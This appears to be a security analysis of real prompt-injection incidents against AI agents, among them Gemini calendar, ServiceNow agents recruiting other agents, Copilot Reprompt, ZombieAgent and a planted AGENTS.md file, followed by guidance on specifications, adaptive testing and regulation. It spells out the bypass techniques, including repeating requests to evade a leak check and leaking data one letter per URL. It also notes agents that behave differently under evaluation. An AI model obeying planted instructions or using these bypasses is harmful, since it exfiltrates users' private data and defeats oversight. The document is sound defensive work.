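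A better filter is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. An assistant only needs to read the calendar to answer a question about Tuesday's meetings. Software could have withheld permission to create events, or asked the user before creating one that an outsider could see.

Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, and the published accounts describe only a demonstration. In April, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

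### ServiceNow: agents that recruited other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can use other agents for tasks they can't complete themselves. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested this feature with an account that could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests. In one test, Costello wrote instructions in a ticket's description for any agent reading it to copy in the contents of a confidential ticket, using other agents if necessary. An administrator's account then started an agent that reads and categorises tickets, and this agent recruited another that could edit records. Both worked with the administrator's permissions, so they could open the confidential ticket and copy its contents into Costello's. In other tests, agents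 gave a malicious user the administrator role and sent records out by email.

This is the confused deputy problem that David C describes. ServiceNow's access rules stopped Costello's account from opening the confidential ticket directly, but no check compared who could read that ticket with who could read the ticket it was copied into. FIDES makes this comparison when its labels list permitted readers.

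ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow has a case, because it sells cooperation between agents and customers can change the settings. But the defaults group agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them find each other, often without the customer realising. Costello thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves, which seems reasonable for something this powerful.

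An agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that edits records if the two are on separate teams, and AppOmni's own advice includes separating agents this way. Costello was therefore too pessimistic about the demonstrated attack when he told AdExchanger that only human approval could fix the problem. AppOmni also recommends approval for tools that change records or send email. No one has reported a real attack of this kind on a ServiceNow customer.

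### Reprompt: a check on the first request only

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. A link to Copilot can include a question, which Copilot runs as if the user had typed it, so the victim only had to click a link containing the attacker's instructions. Copilot could reach the user's name, location, recently opened files and past conversations, and it sent data to the attacker's server by including it in URLs.

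Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it applied only to the first request. The researchers got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the first request but not the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

The attacker's server could then send new instructions based on the information it had received, even after the victim closed the chat. Inspecting the original link wouldn't have revealed these later instructions.

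Isolating untrusted data wouldn't have been enough here, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request. A planner like CaMeL's treats that request as trusted, so it would have included the theft in its plan, though CaMeL's policies might still have blocked the transfer. Copilot could instead have shown the text from the link and waited for the user to submit it, but many people would probably have pressed Enter without reading it.

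Microsoft had patched the flaw by late January 2026. It didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. Varonis presents the attack as a demonstration.

### ZombieAgent: one web page for each letter

In the ShadowLeak attack, researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and put private data into a web address. The agent requested that address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have had no trace of the request on its own computers. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025. ChatGPT also began refusing to alter web addresses it was given.

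Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around that rule. The attacker's email supplied a separate address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order. To leak "anna", it would open the pages for A, N, N and A. Radware also numbered the addresses by position to preserve the order, so a block of ten characters needed 360 addresses (36 for each position).

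A second safeguard also worked in only one direction. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after it used a connected account, such as Gmail, in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. A malicious file that the user shared once could therefore plant an instruction in memory to look up the attacker's email before every reply. Radware also made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to those addresses, much like the worm that Greshake and colleagues had anticipated.

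Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe the fix or mention any victims. Safe Url, which OpenAI described in January 2026, would block the letter pages unless they were already in its index of public addresses. An attacker might get them indexed by publishing them in advance, a practical example of the small leaks Embrace The Red warned about.

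### A channel between isolated sandboxes

In the second half of 2026, Check Point Research found a way for one ChatGPT user to send hidden instructions to another user's session. OpenAI had isolated the sandboxes in which ChatGPT runs each user's code, but ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* explains that the sandboxes could all reach the same internal service for distributing software packages. One account could write text into that service's records, and another could read it.

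The attack began with a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT also carried out the attacker's hidden task. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it back through the package service. The conversation looked normal apart from a small "Talked to Gmail" notice.

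Limiting outgoing traffic is little use if sandboxes can write data to an approved internal service where other users can read it. Making the service read-only for sandboxes, or giving each user a separate copy, would have closed this channel. OpenAI withdrew the service.

Other attacks from the same months exploited weaknesses in how products involve the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which the agent Manus decoded and ran a program hidden in an email, and warned the user only afterwards. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another browser extension could fake the click that starts one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, making Claude read the user's Gmail. This happened silently if the user had let Claude act without asking.

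### Penetration tests of two company products

Outsiders rarely see how a commercial agent works inside. In May 2026, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM published *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, which reports the results of two penetration tests their team ran in 2025. In a penetration test, security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the assistant read the report, looked for the faulty code and proposed a fix. On a public project, an outsider could write the report. The assistant often relied on the report even when the code contradicted it, so a made-up error message could lead it to recommend a harmful change. The testers could also hide instructions from the owner in formatting that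 GitHub doesn't display, because the assistant read the raw text.

The assistant could run only approved commands, but two of these had little-known features for running other programs. The developers had blocked one feature but missed a similar one. The testers used the missed feature to take control of the container the assistant ran in. They connected the container to an outside server and found that the container could reach stored copies of other projects' code.

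The second product let customers build their own agents and give them tools written in Python. The attacker was a customer, so they didn't need to plant text for the agent to read. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run code without involving the model. The container had no limits on outgoing traffic and held certificates and details of internal systems. It also kept files from earlier sessions, which another customer might have been able to read.

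The first product's developers had argued that an owner who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but people can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. Both teams had also relied on existing infrastructure or on customers to add protections later. The company's monitoring ignored the assistant's activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

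Eykholt and colleagues recommend four kinds of control:

- **Sandboxing:** agents should run code with few privileges and connect only to approved destinations.
- **Access control:** permission to use a tool should depend on the user, the data and the current task, not just on a general role.
- **Checks on inputs and outputs:** software should look for hidden instructions, validate tool calls and remove secrets from results.
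- **Logging:** records should include the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so that investigators can see why it misbehaved.

They doubt that ordinary developers can build all this, and want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes instead. Their review of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, supports their view. By February 2026, OpenClaw had many of these controls, but the rules applied at so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them, and its main session ran outside the sandbox by default.

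Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. The testers had the first product's source code, which sped up their work, though they believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it.

### Are criminals doing this too?

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month. Software searched for known phrases, Gemini classified the intent behind each match, and people checked the results. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to steer AI summaries or keep AI agents away.

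Google found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete users' files, all of them crude. It saw no large-scale use of the methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. The search also left out most social media and couldn't cover private email. It looked for known phrases, so it will miss attacks written like office notes.

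*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text.

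Some attackers are after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from the same month, describes criminals selling tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint had not yet seen these techniques used regularly, and suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

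TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, from autumn 2026, describes the clearest case of a malicious attack on an agent. Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md planted in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with that name as instructions from their user. The file looked like engineering notes and told the agent to install malware and steal session tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before meaningful damage occurred, and that it reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code.

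The agents' developers bear some responsibility here, although Forever Security sees nothing for them to patch because the agents are designed to follow such files. Websites can put files in the Downloads folder without asking, so an agent that follows instructions in files there is treating untrusted content as trusted.

Ordinary flaws in the software around an agent can also cause losses. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that attackers had broken into 56 customer projects at the hosting company Mittwald. They exploited a flaw in the server that connects customers' AI assistants to their accounts. The report contains no sign of prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the breach.

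### Which design decision would have stopped each attack?

Developers have published little about their fixes, so these matches are inferences from how each attack worked:

| Case | Decision that would probably have stopped it | How certain is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Load no outside images in answers, even through an approved service | Strong for the automatic leak, but the user could still have clicked the link |
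| Gemini calendar | Withhold event creation when the user only asks a question | Strong for this attack, weaker if the user has asked for a new event |
| ServiceNow | Keep agents that read tickets apart from agents that edit records | Strong for the copied ticket, but some jobs need both abilities |
| Reprompt | Apply the leak check to every request, and never run text from a link automatically | Uncertain, because the check could miss disguised data and users may submit text unread |
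| ZombieAgent | Open only addresses that are already public | Uncertain, because an attacker might publish the letter pages first |
| ChatGPT's shared package service | Give sandboxes no shared place to write | Strong for this channel, but other shared services could have the same flaw |
| GitHub assistant | Run it in a sandbox with no open network access and no other projects' code | Strong against theft of other projects' code, but no help against a harmful fix |
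| AGENTS.md file | Ignore instruction files in folders that websites can write to | Uncertain, because nobody established how the file arrived, and a copied project could contain one too |

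## How are these protections specified and tested before release?

The leak check that failed in Microsoft Copilot covered only the first request. Someone could have found this gap by reading an exact description of the check, without running an attack. Designers can expose such gaps by writing down what each protection covers, when it runs and what happens if it fails. Testers then try to break the protections before release.

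### A specification for the office assistant

A specification is useful if software can enforce each entry or a tester can check it. "The assistant handles personal data responsibly" allows neither. A short version for the office assistant might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | The mailbox, calendar, contact list and shared files, any passwords in them, and the user's ability to send email in their own name |
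| Identity | The assistant has its own account, which reaches only this user's data, and credentials that expire after each task |
| Trusted sources | The system prompt, requests the user types, the company directory, and sender addresses that the mail server has authenticated |
| Untrusted sources | The subject, body and attachments of every email, calendar descriptions, pasted text, the assistant's saved notes, and anything without a label |
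| Reading tools | Email: only messages the request concerns. Calendar: free and busy times, with details only if the user asks about an event. Contacts: one named person at a time |
| Email-sending tool | One recipient, whose address comes from the directory, the user's typed request or the email the user asked to answer. Attachments only from the shared folder, and never the salary file |
| Flows of personal data | Work contact details may go to colleagues. Health details go only to a person the user has named for that purpose. The full contact list goes to nobody |
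| Order of actions | After reading a shared file, no email to outsiders in the same session |
| Actions needing approval | The first email to any outside address, and any calendar event an outsider can see. The request shows the real address and the full content |
| When a check fails | Block the call, log it, tell the assistant which rule applied and continue the task. If the policy software doesn't respond, run no call that sends or changes anything |
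| Tests to pass | No success in 300 separate attack runs, at least 95% of the harmless tasks that an unprotected assistant completes, and at most one approval request per ten harmless tasks |

The thresholds in the last row are only examples, and a hospital would probably want stricter ones.

Designers often grant permissions more widely than this. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe two cases similar to the office assistant. One is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and the other is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys.

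The office assistant's policy also has to run before every call. In another of the agencies' examples, a support agent checks permissions only once, at start-up, and stores the answers. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can use account functions that should have needed a new check each time.

Ordinary software can enforce most of the entries exactly, but the rule on health details depends on a detector that will miss some of them. The specification should mark entries that depend on imperfect detectors so that nobody relies on them to stop a deliberate attack.

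If the policy software crashes, the company can stop the assistant or let it continue unchecked. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) considers blocking the only acceptable default where regulators require the guarantee. Letting the assistant continue would also give attackers a reason to crash the software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping some functions available during a failure, which is why the office assistant can still read mail but not send it while the policy software is down.

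The agencies also recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. A hijacked agent might classify sending out the contact list as a routine action that needs no approval.

### Attackers who know the rules

Adaptive attackers have broken many defences that passed static tests, so the people testing the office assistant should have its specification in front of them. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for protections that sit outside the model, such as a policy on tool calls. The attacker knows the policy and tries four methods, which would work as follows against the office assistant:

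- The attacker sends a planted email, sees which calls the policy blocked, and rewrites the email until one gets through.
- Where an outsider can influence the labels, the attacker forges the origin of the data, for example by making text look as if it came from the company directory.
- The attacker writes an email that persuades the user to approve the harmful action.
- The attacker tries to learn a secret from the assistant's visible behaviour, such as whether it sends a reply.

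The protocol measures how often the attacker's action is carried out, how many tasks the protected agent completes compared with an unprotected one, how often the protected agent asks for approval, and how much time and computation the protection adds.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a single hand-written attack, so their test provides no evidence about the other methods. It does show why testers should first run the attacks on an unprotected agent, since none worked in the Workspace environment even without Progent. The researchers read the log of a typical task and found that the model had received the planted text but did not act on it while answering a question about the calendar. The model could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so inability explains only some of the failed attacks.

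Attacks worked much better in the Slack and Banking environments, where the user's own tasks involved posting messages or paying money. The office assistant's tests should therefore include plenty of requests to send something, since testing it only on summaries would probably make it look safer than it is.

The average attack success rate with Progent varied little across the researchers' three runs (a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points), so the result is repeatable on those tasks. Every run used the same tasks, so the repeats don't increase the sample size.

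Testers need to measure usefulness separately, without attacks. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5% in Workspace but stayed at 31.9% in Banking. Every case included an attack, so these figures don't show how Progent affects ordinary office work. Testers could give the office assistant the same harmless requests with and without its protections, including some that look suspicious, such as sending bank details to the payroll department. With 100 requests and a completion rate around 80%, the margin of error on each rate is about eight percentage points, so testers could easily miss a five-point loss.

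The test mailbox should also look real. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them.

### Separate results for each layer

If testers report only the final result, nobody can tell which protection produced it. A model that ignores every planted email leaves the policy untested, and next year's model might not ignore them. Five kinds of run would separate the layers:

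| Run | What is switched on | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The model alone | Whether the attacks work at all |
| Model and filter | The filter, but no policy | How often attackers hijack the model despite the filter |
| Policy alone | The policy, with a script proposing the attacker's calls | Which harmful calls the rules allow |
| Whole system | Everything, with real people answering approval requests | What an attacker could achieve in practice |
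| Harmless tasks | Everything, with no attack | Lost usefulness, false alarms and oversharing |

Like the test in *Bounded Agents*, the policy run assumes that the attacker already controls the model. A fixed rule always returns the same result for the same call, so testers need to try each call only once. They can write a test for every forbidden call they can think of, such as an email to an address that contains the company's domain but doesn't end with it, but they would find it much harder to think of every series of permitted calls that together amount to theft.

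In the whole-system test, the people answering approval requests shouldn't know which ones come from an attack. A simulated user who approves everything is a useful worst case, but a simulated user who refuses everything would hide any weakness in the other layers.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose all 300 attacks fail. If each had the same chance p of succeeding, and they were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

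(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success, while a single success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on earlier failures. Testers can therefore count a whole attack run as one trial, starting each run afresh on a new scenario and allowing, say, 100 emails. If 300 runs all fail, the testers can conclude that this attacker would succeed within 100 emails in at most about 1% of similar scenarios. This is a much stronger result than 300 failed emails, but it could take 30,000 emails to get.

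Reusing scenarios saves less work than it seems to. If testers run each of 30 scenarios ten times, and an attack's success depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have closer to 30 trials than 300. If no attack succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would then be about 9.5%.

A pass also means less if the company keeps trying until it gets one. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing. If the company submits ten versions that are no better than the first, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A better system, with a true rate of 0.2%, would still fail the same test about 45% of the time. Companies should therefore report every round of testing, including the failures.

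The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. If testers planted instructions only in emails, 300 failed attacks would provide no evidence about instructions planted in calendar invitations, and a new attack method might work every time.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

The cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is the only one of the main documents that is law, and it names few concrete controls. The voluntary documents include the six agencies' guidance and the Frontier Model Forum brief, which cites a Top 10 for agentic applications that the security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. The US standards institute, NIST, has contributed to two more. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's ten tenets for managing agents' identities, and the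 National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST and two other US agencies published for handling incidents.

| Document | Binding? | How concrete is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission) | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | It sets goals and leaves the choice of controls to the company |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners) | No | It names many controls, such as approved lists of tools and versions, and human approval before deleting critical records |
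| Industry brief, June 2026 (Frontier Model Forum) | No | It names some controls, such as testing unvetted tools in a sandbox before they reach real data |
| NIST's identity tenets, October 2026 (Biometric Update) | No | It gives principles, with a practice guide to follow |
| US incident practices, October 2026 (National Law Review) | No | It names some controls, such as single-use infrastructure and a monitored gateway for network traffic |
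| OWASP's Top 10, December 2025 | No | The six agencies recommend OWASP's work as a catalogue of risks for threat modelling |

The joint guidance is the most useful of these for writing a specification, but the agencies list dozens of recommendations without ranking them and set no maximum attack success rate. They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An assistant that reads a real mailbox is unlikely to fit that description, so a company that deploys one is departing from their advice.

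According to the industry brief, developers are responsible for the model's resistance to injection, while the company that deploys the agent can restrict its access, isolate it and keep logs. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so most of the office assistant's specification covers what the company can control. The brief acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

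In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). NIST's ten identity tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as a policy outside the model does. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

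The US incident practices have limited relevance to the planted email. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they define a "control incident" as one in which the agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed because an attacker gave the instruction, so a company would have to treat the theft of the contact list as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

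### Article 15 and its new dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against inputs designed to cause model errors and against attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection fits this description, although the article doesn't mention it by name. Companies must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. The Commission is responsible for encouraging the development of benchmarks.

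In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed these rules, which were due to apply from August, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

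An assistant that only handles mail and meetings probably isn't high-risk. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* notes that Annex III includes recruitment, so an assistant that ranks job applicants might be high-risk. The GDPR's duties on personal data apply to the office assistant even if it isn't high-risk.

### Decisions that have to wait for the run

Kaptein and colleagues argue that designers can't fully govern an agent in advance, because its sequence of steps is determined only as it works. The same request may lead to different steps each time, and whether a step is harmless can depend on the steps before it.

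They describe each rule as a function with four inputs:

rule(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

The probability that a step would break the rule depends on the agent's identity and registered details (A), its path so far (P), the step it proposes next (s), and a shared record of what all the company's agents have done (Σ). Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of step, so it can't take the path into account.

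Software can check three of the eight example rules before a task starts: that nobody has altered the agent since it was registered, that its documentation is complete, and that it is running within permitted hours. The other five depend on what happens during the task. One of them scores any attempt to send data outside the company by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If the company rates sensitivity from 0 to 4 and gives the contact list a 3, an email to an outsider scores 0 before the agent has read anything sensitive and 3/4 once it has opened the list.

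Combining the rules is harder. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined score is:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Ten rules that each score 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the software might block an email that no single rule would have stopped. The formula gives a true probability only if the rules are independent. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough data to calibrate the scores, and they report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which makes this kind of software.

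Many rules depend on the path, meaning the steps the assistant has already taken, but this is only a limited objection to design-time controls. Designers can write a rule before release that bans emailing outsiders after reading a shared file, and software then applies it during the run. Designers can't know in advance the facts that the rule needs, such as which files the assistant has opened, where an address came from and whether the user approves this particular email.

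The objection is stronger for agents that can run code. Such an agent could write its own function for sending email and bypass the tool that the policy guards. A specification written in advance can't list that function. Kaptein and colleagues recommend removing the ability to run code or confining it to a sandbox.

Designers can prepare for behaviour that no rule anticipated by giving an operator a way to stop the assistant. The six agencies also recommend cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

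A gradual release can reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. Kaptein and colleagues suggest first running new rules in a mode that records violations without blocking them. That would reveal false alarms but leave the assistant unprotected, so the company should do it while the assistant can only save drafts. The company could then let the assistant email colleagues, and later outsiders, which fits the agencies' advice to increase an agent's autonomy in stages.

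### What to retest after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tools, rules and system prompt that was tested. To detect changes, Kaptein and colleagues store a hash of the agent's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the definition does. Before each task, software compares the stored hash with the current one and rejects an agent that has changed since it was last registered. This catches a new prompt or tool, but it may miss a provider updating the model behind an unchanged name, or a connected service adding a function to an existing tool.

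The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Every run that involves the model, with attackers starting afresh, and all the harmless tasks |
| A new tool, or a new function in an old one | Every route from untrusted content to that tool, and its combinations with tools that read private data |
| A new rule or filter threshold | The scripted calls or filter tests, and the harmless tasks |
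| A new source of data | Its trust labels, forged records in its format, and how much of its personal data the detector finds |

A new model needs to be tested against new attacks, because attackers tailored the old ones to the previous model. Policies that a model writes also need new tests when the model changes, unlike fixed rules. Narisetty and colleagues note that a stronger policy-writing model might resist more attacks or be vulnerable to different ones.

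The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one that worked. If a new model fails its tests, the office assistant can stay on the old one, but only until the provider retires it.
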